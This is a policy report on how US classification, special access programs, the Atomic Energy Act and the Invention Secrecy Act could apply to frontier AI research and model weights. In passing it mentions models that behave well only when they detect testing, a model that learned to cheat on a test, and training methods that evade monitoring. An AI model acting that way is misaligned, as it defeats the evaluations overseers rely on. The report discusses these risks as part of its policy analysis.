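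**Publication.** Researchers outside the cleared unit could publish as before, but those inside could not publish anything that revealed items listed in the contract's security specification. The agency can also add its own security requirements to the contract, so the company should check whether it needs approval before saying anything about the project. The restrictions would still apply to people who return from the cleared unit to ordinary research. If one of them had learned from the classified run that a certain training method worked unusually well, and the specification covered that fact, she could not put it in a paper or share it with the chatbot team.

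**Travel and contacts.** Cleared employees must report foreign travel and certain contacts with foreigners, and the government reviews these reports for signs of a threat. A researcher who attends conferences abroad and has co-authors in several countries could have to file many reports that her uncleared colleagues do not. The company must separately report suspicious approaches to its cleared staff and any adverse information it learns about them, although it may not base a report on rumor.

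**Inspection.** DCSA reviews each cleared company periodically and can arrive unannounced. The eCFR text allows a review to cover employees and "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor", so inspectors could in principle search ordinary offices as well as secure rooms. This is a good reason to put classified work in a subsidiary with its own premises. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so and has corrected what it found. If a rule is impractical, the company can ask for a waiver, but it must explain why and propose an alternative.

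**Insider threats.** The company must run a program to gather and report signs that an insider might do harm. The rule defines an insider as a cleared employee with authorized access to any government or company resource, so the program could cover a cleared engineer's behavior on the ordinary office network but would not have to cover uncleared colleagues. That leaves out many of the people who could steal a commercial model. For example, Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with American residency, for allegedly hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. As a non-citizen, he could not have held an ordinary clearance. The duty to report possible espionage to the FBI is broader and applies at all of a cleared company's locations.

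If classified information leaks, the company must investigate at once and report the loss, and its final report must name whoever was mainly responsible. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. It can also invalidate a clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets it continue existing ones if the agency concerned agrees.

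### How far developers are already inside

Several leading developers already do business in this system. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI and Oracle are among the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements for classified networks. The Defense Department has since added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. OpenAI's cleared employees may not see classified information until their employer has a facility clearance, so OpenAI or a unit of it presumably has one. The public announcements do not reveal whether these clearances cover whole companies or only small subsidiaries.

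The distinction matters less for the security of the models than one might expect, because the industrial security rules protect the government's information and not the company's. A developer could have an excellent record with DCSA and still protect its most valuable model poorly. Under the rule on cyberattacks, for example, the Defense Department can ask for access to a cleared defense contractor's equipment after an attack, but the company has to grant it only so that the department can find out whether information created by or for the department was stolen. If spies copied the weights of a commercial model and took nothing else, this rule would give the department no right to examine the servers.

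Several proposals try to close this gap. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the federal government must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Under the present program, a developer can avoid inspections by declining classified work, so its security is largely a business decision. Their argument is persuasive to the extent that a theft would harm the country more than the company. A developer whose model weights are stolen still has its customers, at least for a while, so it may spend less on protection than the public would want.

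In Congress, a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act would have the government write an "AI Security Playbook". The provision covers the protection of model weights, insider threats, network access, counterintelligence and clearance decisions, a list that ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, likens to a security officer's checklist. It also directs the Director of National Intelligence to consult AI developers and researchers. Nothing in ClearanceJobs' account would oblige a developer to follow the playbook, but the site still expects a surge in demand for cleared AI specialists, whom it calls a central line of defense. If a developer required clearances of everyone who builds its models, however, it would lose its non-citizen researchers, some of whom would probably go to work for its foreign competitors.

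The administration has offered companies help that would not require clearances. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies to secure the most advanced models, which could include help with vetting staff. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that developers match the vetting to the job. For most employees, they would simply check immigration status and official watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities would answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a government background investigation. The article also recommends that developers log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a model can produce sensitive information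 that was never in a file.

This approach looks at a person's contacts and conduct, whereas the clearance system begins with citizenship. That suits a workforce where many of the most useful people are foreign, and it would also flag an American with heavy debts and access to the weights. One obstacle is the law in California, where most leading developers have their headquarters. An employer that commissions an investigative report on an employee from an outside firm must tell the employee what the inquiry covers and let him ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to hand a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive details and give the company only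 a recommendation. The drawback is that the employee might lose his access without learning why.

### Compliance without classification

A government could also require or encourage strong security at AI companies without classifying anything. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines seven American schemes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It finds that such schemes need capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Schemes that were weak in any of these had more frequent security gaps.

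Their strictest model is a mandatory scheme for all developers of high-risk general-purpose AI. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies in person, try to break into their systems, and require quarterly risk reports. It could impose rising penalties and ultimately suspend a company's operations. The team rates this model highest for security and likely compliance and considers it best able to protect against attacks by foreign states, but it also places the heaviest burden on industry. Unlike a facility clearance, it would apply to a developer that had never sold anything to the government.

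A milder model would use the government's buying power. Developers that wanted federal customers would need an authorization, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses and periodic audits by outside assessors. As in industrial security, a company could avoid the rules by giving up the business. Requirements strict enough to stop a foreign intelligence service might therefore drive developers away. That risk has probably fallen since the report appeared, because many leading developers now have government contracts they would not want to lose.

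The industry could instead run its own certification scheme, with outside audits and a public register of certified companies. Mitch and colleagues expect this to produce weaker standards, because the members would have to agree to them, but they also think companies might follow rules more faithfully if they had helped to write them. Under the lightest option, which has no enforcement, the government would help to set standards, share intelligence about threats, and give developers more access to its penetration testers and staff-vetting programs. The June 2026 memorandum's offer to willing companies is closest to this option, which the team rates lowest for security.

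These ratings are the team's judgments, informed by other industries, and nobody has tried any of the four models on AI developers at full scale. The choice among them depends largely on how much harm one thinks a stolen AI model could do, but also on who is prepared to act. Congress would have to pass a new law to create the mandatory scheme, whereas the White House could introduce the authorization for federal use through its own procurement rules.

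## Special access programs: the extra layer of restriction

Thousands of entities hold a facility clearance. To restrict its most sensitive information to a much smaller group, the government can set up a special access program (SAP), which admits only people an official has approved for that particular program.

### Who can create a program, and on what grounds

Section 4.3 of Executive Order 13526 lets only six officials and their principal deputies set up a special access program (SAP), unless the president authorizes someone else. The six are the attorney general, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of four departments: State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The commerce secretary is not on the list, so the Commerce Department's AI testing center could not put its own findings in a SAP without the president's authorization or another department's help.

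Unless a statute requires the program, the official must make a specific finding that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the normal criteria for deciding who may have access at that level are insufficient to protect it. If Chinese intelligence badly wanted the weights of a military model, that would help to show an exceptional threat, but the official would still have to explain why limiting access to people with Top Secret clearances and a need-to-know would not be enough.

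The order also requires that the number of people who ordinarily have access be "reasonably small" and in proportion to the extra protection, but it gives no figure. Officials must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum", and the agency head or principal deputy must review each one every year.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies these rules to military work. It reserves SAPs for the department's most sensitive classified information about advanced systems, capabilities, technologies and operations. A SAP therefore adds protection only to information that already meets the four conditions for classification. If a company's privately built model fails the condition about government ownership or control, an official cannot avoid that requirement by calling the model a SAP.

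The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) lists the steps for setting up a program. A military service or other component first asks for a temporary project to hold the information. Within 45 days it must submit a plan that describes the information in plain language, explains why ordinary safeguards are insufficient, and sets criteria for ending the program. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days, the project ends unless it has a waiver. By then, an AI model that prompted the request might no longer be among the best. The deputy secretary must approve any program for information that is "new and novel", a description that would fit many AI projects.

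### What people confuse with a SAP

A special access program (SAP) is not simply a higher classification level. Some SAPs are classified only Secret, yet a Top Secret clearance does not entitle an officer to enter them.

Sensitive compartmented information is more closely related to SAPs. It covers intelligence sources and methods, under control systems that the Director of National Intelligence runs. Government documents differ on whether it counts as a kind of SAP. Intelligence agencies use the broader term "controlled access program", and the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires the director to brief Congress on each one at least twice a year. An AI model that processes intercepted telephone calls would probably fall under the intelligence rules, while a model that steers a drone would fall under the Defense Department's.

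"Black project" is a journalist's phrase that these rules don't define. It usually means a program whose existence is secret, but the existence of many SAPs is not secret.

### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The Defense Department may admit that an acknowledged SAP exists, but the technologies and methods inside it stay classified. It could announce, for example, that it was training a model to find submarines but keep the model's success rate secret. Disclosing the program makes it easier to recruit engineers and explain a large new data center.

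The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is secret from everyone without authorization. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as a former example. The 2009 order allows an agency that receives a Freedom of Information Act request to refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist, if the answer is itself classified. A researcher who asked about a secret military language model might therefore get the same reply whether or not the model existed. Foreign governments are in a similar position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) includes SAPs among the institutions the United States could use to reassure them about its AI.

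A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP that the secretary of defense has exempted from the normal reports to Congress. The waiver reduces the number of lawmakers who know about the program, but it does not raise the classification level or make the information more dangerous.

### How a person gets in

People cannot apply to join a SAP. Someone who already has access must nominate the candidate and explain why she needs the information and what she would contribute. She also needs a current clearance at the right level, an acceptable background investigation or enrollment in continuous vetting, and a favorable decision under the SAP eligibility rules. She must accept that she may be given a random polygraph examination about espionage. A program can make the polygraph a condition of entry for every candidate only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves.

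A designated official then approves or rejects the nomination. An approved candidate is "read in", which means attending a briefing on the program and signing a nondisclosure agreement specific to it. The department records who has access in a central database, and people who leave go through a debriefing.

The work takes place in a facility that the Department of Defense has accredited for SAP material, on networks it has authorized for that purpose. The department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) also covers inspections of people entering and leaving, controls on electronic devices, annual inventories and reports of foreign travel. AI engineers could not take a problem back to their desks or paste an error message into their employer's public chatbot. Contractors see only the SAP information that their own contract covers.

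Under the Department of Defense's instruction, foreign nationals also need a clearance equivalent to the American one and an access agreement negotiated with their own government. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense normally decides whether a foreign government may receive the information. An AI developer could not get its Canadian chief scientist into a program just by showing that the work would fail without him.

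The nomination rule also makes independent testing harder. Suppose a university researcher is the leading expert on models that behave well only when they detect that they are being tested. If the program is unacknowledged, she cannot offer to help, and an insider must realize that her expertise matters. The department has tried to loosen this for some programs. Officials deciding on access to "Joint Force Integration" SAPs, which are meant for wider sharing across the military, must consider whether a person could help separate programs work together. They may not consider this for "Strategic Enabler" SAPs, which protect capabilities for strategic competition and have tighter limits on sharing. An unusually capable AI model could plausibly fall into this second category, where outside expertise would be hardest to bring in.

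### Carve-outs: replacing the usual inspector

DCSA usually inspects cleared defense contractors. The secretary or deputy secretary can approve a "carve-out," which relieves DCSA of its duty to inspect a company's work on a particular SAP. The part of the department that runs the program then arranges the inspections.

Carve-outs are becoming standard because the 2024 instruction requires every component that still relies on DCSA for oversight of SAP contractors to choose a different security office by July 2029. The new office's oversight must at least match the standards and frequency required by the ordinary industrial security rules, so a carve-out does not exempt a company from inspection.

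This arrangement has a reasonable justification. An inspector who has never been read in cannot check whether engineers are protecting the right information, and reading in a separate agency adds people to the access list. But the inspectors will work for, or be chosen by, the organization that wants the program to succeed, so they may hesitate to report a fault that would stop work for months. The company's other inspectors might not know enough to notice the fault, because the contract's security specification for an unacknowledged program can itself be classified.

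For an AI developer, the split could also hide problems that affect both sides. If DCSA found a careless system administrator in the ordinary classified business who also looked after machines in an unacknowledged program, it might not know that there was anyone else to warn. The rules require the department's central SAP office to tell other SAP offices when someone loses access, but that helps only after somebody has removed the person's access.

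### What Congress learns

Congress wrote its main reporting rules for military SAPs in 1987. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code provides for an annual report to the armed services and appropriations committees on the cost, milestones and purpose of each program. A separate annual report justifies each new program and lists existing programs with similar technology or missions. According to a note in the code, the requirement to submit these reports ended on 31 December 2021 under a 2016 law.

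The note does not affect the notices that section 119 requires for particular events. A program may not begin until 30 days after the committees receive notice. The secretary must normally also give 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making its secrets public.

The department's instruction specifies the 30-day wait only for a new "umbrella", a top-level group of related programs. Officials can add a new capability to an existing program with fewer formal steps, although the central SAP office must notify the defense committees of changes in what a program protects. If the department already had a suitable program for autonomous weapons, it could add a new AI model to it without creating a new program.

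The secretary can waive part of the reporting requirement, case by case, by leaving information out of a report to the committees if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for leaving it out, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such lawmakers. The 2024 instruction also allows access for the staff directors and one security manager of each defense or intelligence committee with jurisdiction. Anyone else in Congress needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary.

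The personal staff of members of Congress cannot get access to any SAP, waived or not. A committee chair who learned of a waived AI program would therefore have few people to help her judge it. If she read that the model had passed its safety tests, she could not ask an outside computer scientist whether they were the right tests. Department of Defense policy also forbids contractors to give SAP material to members or their staff without approval from the central SAP office.

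The waiver provision does not list the 30-day wait among the requirements that the secretary of defense can waive. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, can waive both those requirements and the wait. He can waive the wait if complying with it would harm national security, and must then inform the chairs and senior minority members. This could matter for AI because those laboratories already run advanced models on classified computers.

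Congress has also tried to ensure that no program escapes its notice. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* applies to SAPs and similar programs that no other reporting law covers, including those set up at the president's direction. The four party leaders in the House and Senate must receive notice 30 days before such a program starts, and nobody may spend money on it until those leaders have been briefed. A secret AI project run from a new office outside the usual departments could fall under this law.

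Since December 2021, another provision has barred the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. The provision is in *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, a section of the U.S. Code mainly about a separate kind of restricted program, but it expressly covers SAPs. It is in tension with the waiver power, which Congress left in place. One way to reconcile them is to treat a briefing for the chair and senior minority member as access for the committee, but ordinary members might well disagree.

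### Cost, duplication and failures to share

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much SAPs cost or how often they repeat each other's work, because the cost reports went to congressional committees, not the public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has limited access. Its staff can be given access for specific projects, usually after the department has consulted committee leaders. They can then audit a program someone already suspects, but this is a poor way to find two programs whose staff don't know they are doing the same work.

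The department's reforms are indirect evidence that overlap and isolation were a concern, since it would have had little reason to reorganize its programs around sharing if sharing had already worked well. The 2024 rules, which incorporate a July 2023 memorandum on reforming SAPs, direct officials to keep similar information in a single program and to create new umbrellas only by exception. Senior officials must ensure that programs do not duplicate or overlap. The rules do not show how much money duplication had wasted or whether the reforms have reduced it.

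Duplication would be expensive in AI, because two programs that each trained a large model, unaware of each other, would pay twice for chips, electricity and scarce engineers. They might also repeat each other's mistakes. If one team discovered that its model had learned to cheat on a test, the other could go on trusting that test for years.

Grouping programs together helps with this but makes them less secure. Someone with access to a program generally also gets access to everything beneath it, unless the central SAP office makes an exception. If all military AI work were grouped under one program, engineers could compare results, but a spy near the top could steal far more. The department could instead share test methods widely and keep weights in separate compartments. That would probably provide much of the benefit of grouping, since a warning about a bad test is useful even to people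 who never see the model that exploited it.

### Three ways AI could enter a SAP

**A weapon designed with AI.** Suppose engineers use a commercial model to design a coating that hides aircraft from radar. The coating is an ordinary subject for a SAP because a rival who learned its formula could start building radar to defeat it, and only a few dozen people may need the formula. The model is just one of the engineers' tools, and its developer can go on selling it.

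The engineers' copy would need protection because its stored conversations would contain the design. If they trained it further on their test results, its weights might also reveal the recipe, and the new version would have to stay inside the program. The developer's support staff would need their own access or would have to stay away from the machine.

The program could not prevent rediscovery. Another company's engineers might ask the public version similar questions and arrive at the same coating without seeing any secrets. A SAP binds only the people it admits, and these engineers would not have signed any agreement.

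The Defense Department might commission a variant of a commercial model, trained on the records of one especially sensitive operation. This fits the rules for special access programs if the variant has few users. If the department offered it to every analyst with a clearance, the program would no longer be "reasonably small". Ordinary classification would then be better, perhaps with the most sensitive records held back.

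The reason for secrecy must also lie in how the government's version differs from the commercial one. If engineers had only stopped the model from refusing military questions, an official might struggle to identify an exceptional threat, since the underlying model would still be on sale. The official could identify one much more easily if the government's version could reveal how American submarines avoid detection.

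To keep such a variant up to date, a cleared team would have to repeat the secret training inside the program every few months, each time the developer released a better public model. If that team discovered a serious flaw in the commercial model, it might be unable to tell the developer's engineers outside the program, and the flaw would remain in a product that hospitals and banks were using.

The 2009 order lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information stays classified afterwards. The provision might cover a flaw that attackers were about to use against hospitals, but it would hardly cover one that could become dangerous next year.

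**A general model that is itself the secret.** A model already on sale to millions of people is very poorly suited to a special access program. The government would first have to meet the condition about ownership or control, which it ordinarily could not do for a company's own product. Limiting access to a short list of people would also be a problem, because every customer already knows that the model exists and can find out much of what it does. Customers would keep what they had learned even after losing their accounts.

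A special access program could protect only the weights. The access list might then be reasonably short, since few employees can copy the weights even at a company with a huge public service, and that service could continue. But this would not solve the ownership problem, and many of the company's own engineers would need program access to repair or improve its most important asset. Strong commercial security could protect the same file without reading anyone in.

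A model that the government commissions and never releases fits a special access program much better. The government can own the weights from the start, keep them in one accredited building, and choose everyone who may use them. No customers have to lose access. If the model were far better than any rival's at breaking into networks, an official could argue that the threat from foreign spies was exceptional and that the pool of people with Top Secret clearances was too large.

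Even here, special access could suit a model less well as the model became more successful. A special aircraft needs a few trained pilots, whereas a general model may be useful to planners, programmers, doctors and translators throughout the armed forces. The Department of Defense's instruction encourages wider use. Programs must tell military planners about a capability once it could have an operational effect within 36 months. They must also propose it for operational use as soon as tests show that it works, or 18 months before it is due to enter service if that comes first. Each new group of users would make the model more valuable, but it would also make the access list longer and harder to describe as small. The department could run the model in a central facility and give planners its answers without the weights, but they would still learn what it could do.

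## Secrecy over knowledge created by private companies and researchers

Congress can go further than the 2009 executive order and impose secrecy on knowledge that the government neither owns nor controls, and it has done so twice. The Atomic Energy Act covers knowledge about nuclear weapons and materials, whoever produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act covers inventions that someone seeks to patent. Congress was not thinking of AI when it passed either law, but people who want a secrecy law for AI research usually start from them.

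### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), it covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data the new Atomic Energy Commission had cleared for publication. A revised act in 1954 added the design of weapons and adopted a milder test for release, "undue risk". It also let private companies see some of the data to build nuclear power stations.

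Ordinary information is classified only if an official decides that it should be, whereas Restricted Data is classified until an official decides otherwise. The definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who owns the information. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a new bomb design at home, without a grant or a clearance, holds Restricted Data as soon as she has the idea. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who discloses it intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will do so, can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

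Restricted Data already covers a little of what AI models produce. If a commercial chatbot worked out an unpublished detail of a nuclear bomb's design, that detail would arguably be Restricted Data, even if no official had ever seen it. A new way to train chatbots or break into computers would fall outside the category, however dangerous it was.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a clearance and had worked from published material, tours of weapons factories and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The Energy Department told the editors that parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the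 government sued.

American courts rarely allow a prior restraint, which is an order that stops speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Judge Robert Warren nevertheless barred *The Progressive* from publishing the article. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes his reasoning that some information is destructive enough to "nullify the right to free speech." He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which provided for injunctions, whereas no statute had authorized an injunction in the Pentagon Papers case. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but he considered it enough that it might help a medium-sized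 country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

The injunction held for about six months. While it was in force, a researcher helping the defense found reports with similar information on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, explained his understanding of the bomb in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. In September 1979 a small Wisconsin daily, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article soon afterwards. No higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret. The doctrine therefore remains in force, but Warren's decision binds no other court.

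The case shows that an injunction can do little once several people are close to the same discovery. The Atomic Energy Act applied to Hansen as much as to Morland, but the government had no practical way to stop every newspaper with a copy of Hansen's letter from publishing it. No public evidence shows that Morland's article helped any country build a bomb, and readers still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep bombs away from terrorists, but the scarcity of those materials is a simpler explanation. That scarcity would not protect against someone who learned a better AI training method and could rent computer chips to try it.

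### SILEX: private technology under the Atomic Energy Act

The government had more success with an Australian company that wanted to cooperate. In the 1990s, Silex Systems developed a process near Sydney that uses lasers to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Both power stations and some bombs need enriched uranium. An American enrichment company agreed in 1996 to fund the work in return for a license, and the two governments then agreed how to share and protect the technology. In 2001 the Energy Department announced that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. This appears to be the only publicly known case in which the department has used the act this way on a private company's technology.

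Silex kept its technology and continued to license it. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant to use the process, although the companies involved did not build it as planned. The government did not have to take over the business to keep the technology secret, because a power company can buy enriched uranium without learning how the lasers work. An AI developer can likewise sell a model's answers without revealing its weights. However, although nobody can reconstruct the lasers from the uranium they help produce, a rival can train an imitation of a model on a large number of its answers.

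The law also fitted this case unusually well. Uranium enrichment clearly falls within the definition of Restricted Data, few people knew the details, and the company needed government approval to sell in the American market. Silex did not fight the decision in court, so the case offers little guidance on what would happen if an AI company challenged classification in court.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

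The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, but it takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. Under the procedure described in USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the head of an interested government agency decides whether publishing the application or granting the patent would harm national security. If so, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order. USPTO then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. Anyone who knowingly breaks the order risks up to two years in prison and the loss of the right to a patent.

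The order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it each year for as long as it believes the national interest requires secrecy. During war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without yearly renewal. The emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 formally lasted until 1978, so agencies did not have to reconsider their orders each year until 1979.

Secrecy orders on patent applications vary in severity. The most lenient kind mainly prevents unlawful exports and still lets the inventor use the technical data widely. A stricter kind requires the inventor to treat classified data in the application like any other classified material. An inventor can petition to disclose the invention or end the order, but the USPTO forwards the petition to a defense agency to decide. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to end an order. Thousands of orders are in force,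 so most owners apparently either accept them or see little point in asking.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025, but this figure is second-hand.

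Most secrecy orders concern inventions that the government helped to pay for (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). The Federation tracks orders on private inventors separately as "John Doe" orders and lists 25 in fiscal year 2023 and none in 2024, so the jump in new orders in 2024 did not come from private inventors. John Doe orders are the closest existing parallel to secrecy over a private AI laboratory's work, because they impose secrecy on people who never agreed to keep a government secret. As of fiscal year 2007, nobody had successfully challenged their constitutionality in court, according to the Federation.

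Once the patent office finds that an application would otherwise qualify for a patent, the act lets the inventor claim compensation from the agency for the harm the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Courts expect proof of actual loss, which is hard to provide when no buyer is allowed to see the invention. An invention may also be released too late to be worth much. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any of the inventions released that year had received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

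For AI, the main weakness of the act is that a developer can avoid it by not applying for a patent. Model weights are poor candidates for patents anyway, and leading developers already protect many of their training methods as trade secrets. If agencies began to issue many secrecy orders on AI methods, more developers would probably stop filing applications, and both the government and the public would see fewer inventions.

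### The cryptography dispute of 1977 to 1981

The government tried to apply this act to academic computer science in the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford and MIT had begun to publish strong encryption methods, including ways for two strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. This worried the NSA, which makes codes for the American government, breaks those of other countries, and had long dominated the field. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms export rules, which treated encryption as a weapon. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the conference went ahead.

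In April 1978 two sets of inventors received secrecy orders at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had developed, without government money, a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

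Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, blamed the Davida order on a bureaucratic mistake. He defended the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to restrict knowledge that public research had already reached. Publicity probably did more than the legal merits to get the orders lifted, since no court ever considered either one. An inventor who lacked a university's support and avoided publicity might have waited far longer.

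In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the arms export rules to license the ideas of private cryptographers would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Inman, the NSA's director, began to argue his case in public, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. In January 1979 he warned that unrestricted discussion of cryptography could damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own.

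The NSA had wanted legal power to prevent publication. At its urging, the American Council on Education brought together academics and the agency's general counsel to look for a compromise, and in February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review instead. Authors could send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes that they would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraints would harm research that businesses and ordinary people needed for their own privacy.

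The compromise held for years, partly because it required so little of researchers. Only some submitted papers, and public cryptography grew into the technology that now protects online payments. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA lost valuable intelligence as a result. The experience suggests that an agency can persuade researchers to delay or alter a few sensitive papers if it explains its reasons, but cannot hold back a whole field this way.

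### Directive 189 and fundamental research

In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which is still the basic American policy on open research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should use classification, and agencies should decide whether to classify research before they fund it.

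The directive gives universities a useful argument against vague restrictions on "sensitive" but unclassified work. It offers much less protection against an AI secrecy law, because it allows restrictions imposed by statute, and a later president could replace it. It also does little for a leading AI laboratory that keeps its best training methods to itself, since those methods are proprietary research. If the laboratory decided to publish one, the method would look more like fundamental research, but the directive's central promise covers only federally funded work.

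### The argument for an AI secrecy law

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They argue that some AI research could help people build systems with catastrophic effects, either because criminals or hostile states misuse them or because nobody can control them. Published results stay available to everyone, so a government that regulates only the release of models would miss the research that lets others build the next one. Congress would have to pass a new law to keep such private research secret, and Mark and Scher's main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act.

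Scher and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a more concrete reason to restrict research in their draft treaty. The institute argues that artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but as algorithms improve, a fixed limit would soon let through models it was meant to stop. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations would match what had once required 10²⁴. By their figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years for the larger run and about nine days for the smaller one.

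The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that could evade monitoring, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted unless it advances general capabilities. An international body would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

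This goes much further than the Atomic Energy Act, which lets cleared people continue secret work. The difference matters to anyone citing the act as a precedent, because a secrecy law could allow the American government and its contractors to continue toward superintelligence in secret, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent. They would also need inspectors to see the research, and a secrecy law would make that harder.

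It is also unclear how well either approach would work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) guesses that criminal penalties might cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. It cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two well-known models with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power. Experiments that small are practically undetectable. However, many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at scale, and large experiments are easier to find. A secrecy law would thus restrict big companies more effectively than researchers who need only a few chips.

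### Free speech and the status of code and weights

The First Amendment is the most serious constitutional obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that an order to keep a research finding secret would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Government lawyers could now cite models that found flaws in classified networks and widely used encryption as evidence that AI can be dangerous, but they would still have to connect that danger to the particular paper they wanted to stop.

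Suppose a researcher wants to publish a working attack on encryption that banks still use. Anyone competent could carry it out at once, and banks could not undo the exposure of secrets that criminals had already read. A judge might well find this damage direct, immediate and irreparable. Now suppose she wants to publish a method that makes training 20 percent cheaper. Somebody else would have to use it to train a dangerous model, and a third person would then have to misuse that model or lose control of it. The eventual harm might be greater, but it is much less direct. Most research that an AI secrecy law would cover is more like the training method.

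Courts have long enforced agreements that require government employees and contractors to submit their writings for review in return for access to secret information. Congress could extend such agreements to developers that want secret government data or help with security. This would raise far fewer constitutional problems than imposing secrecy without consent, but it would not cover developers that declined to sign.

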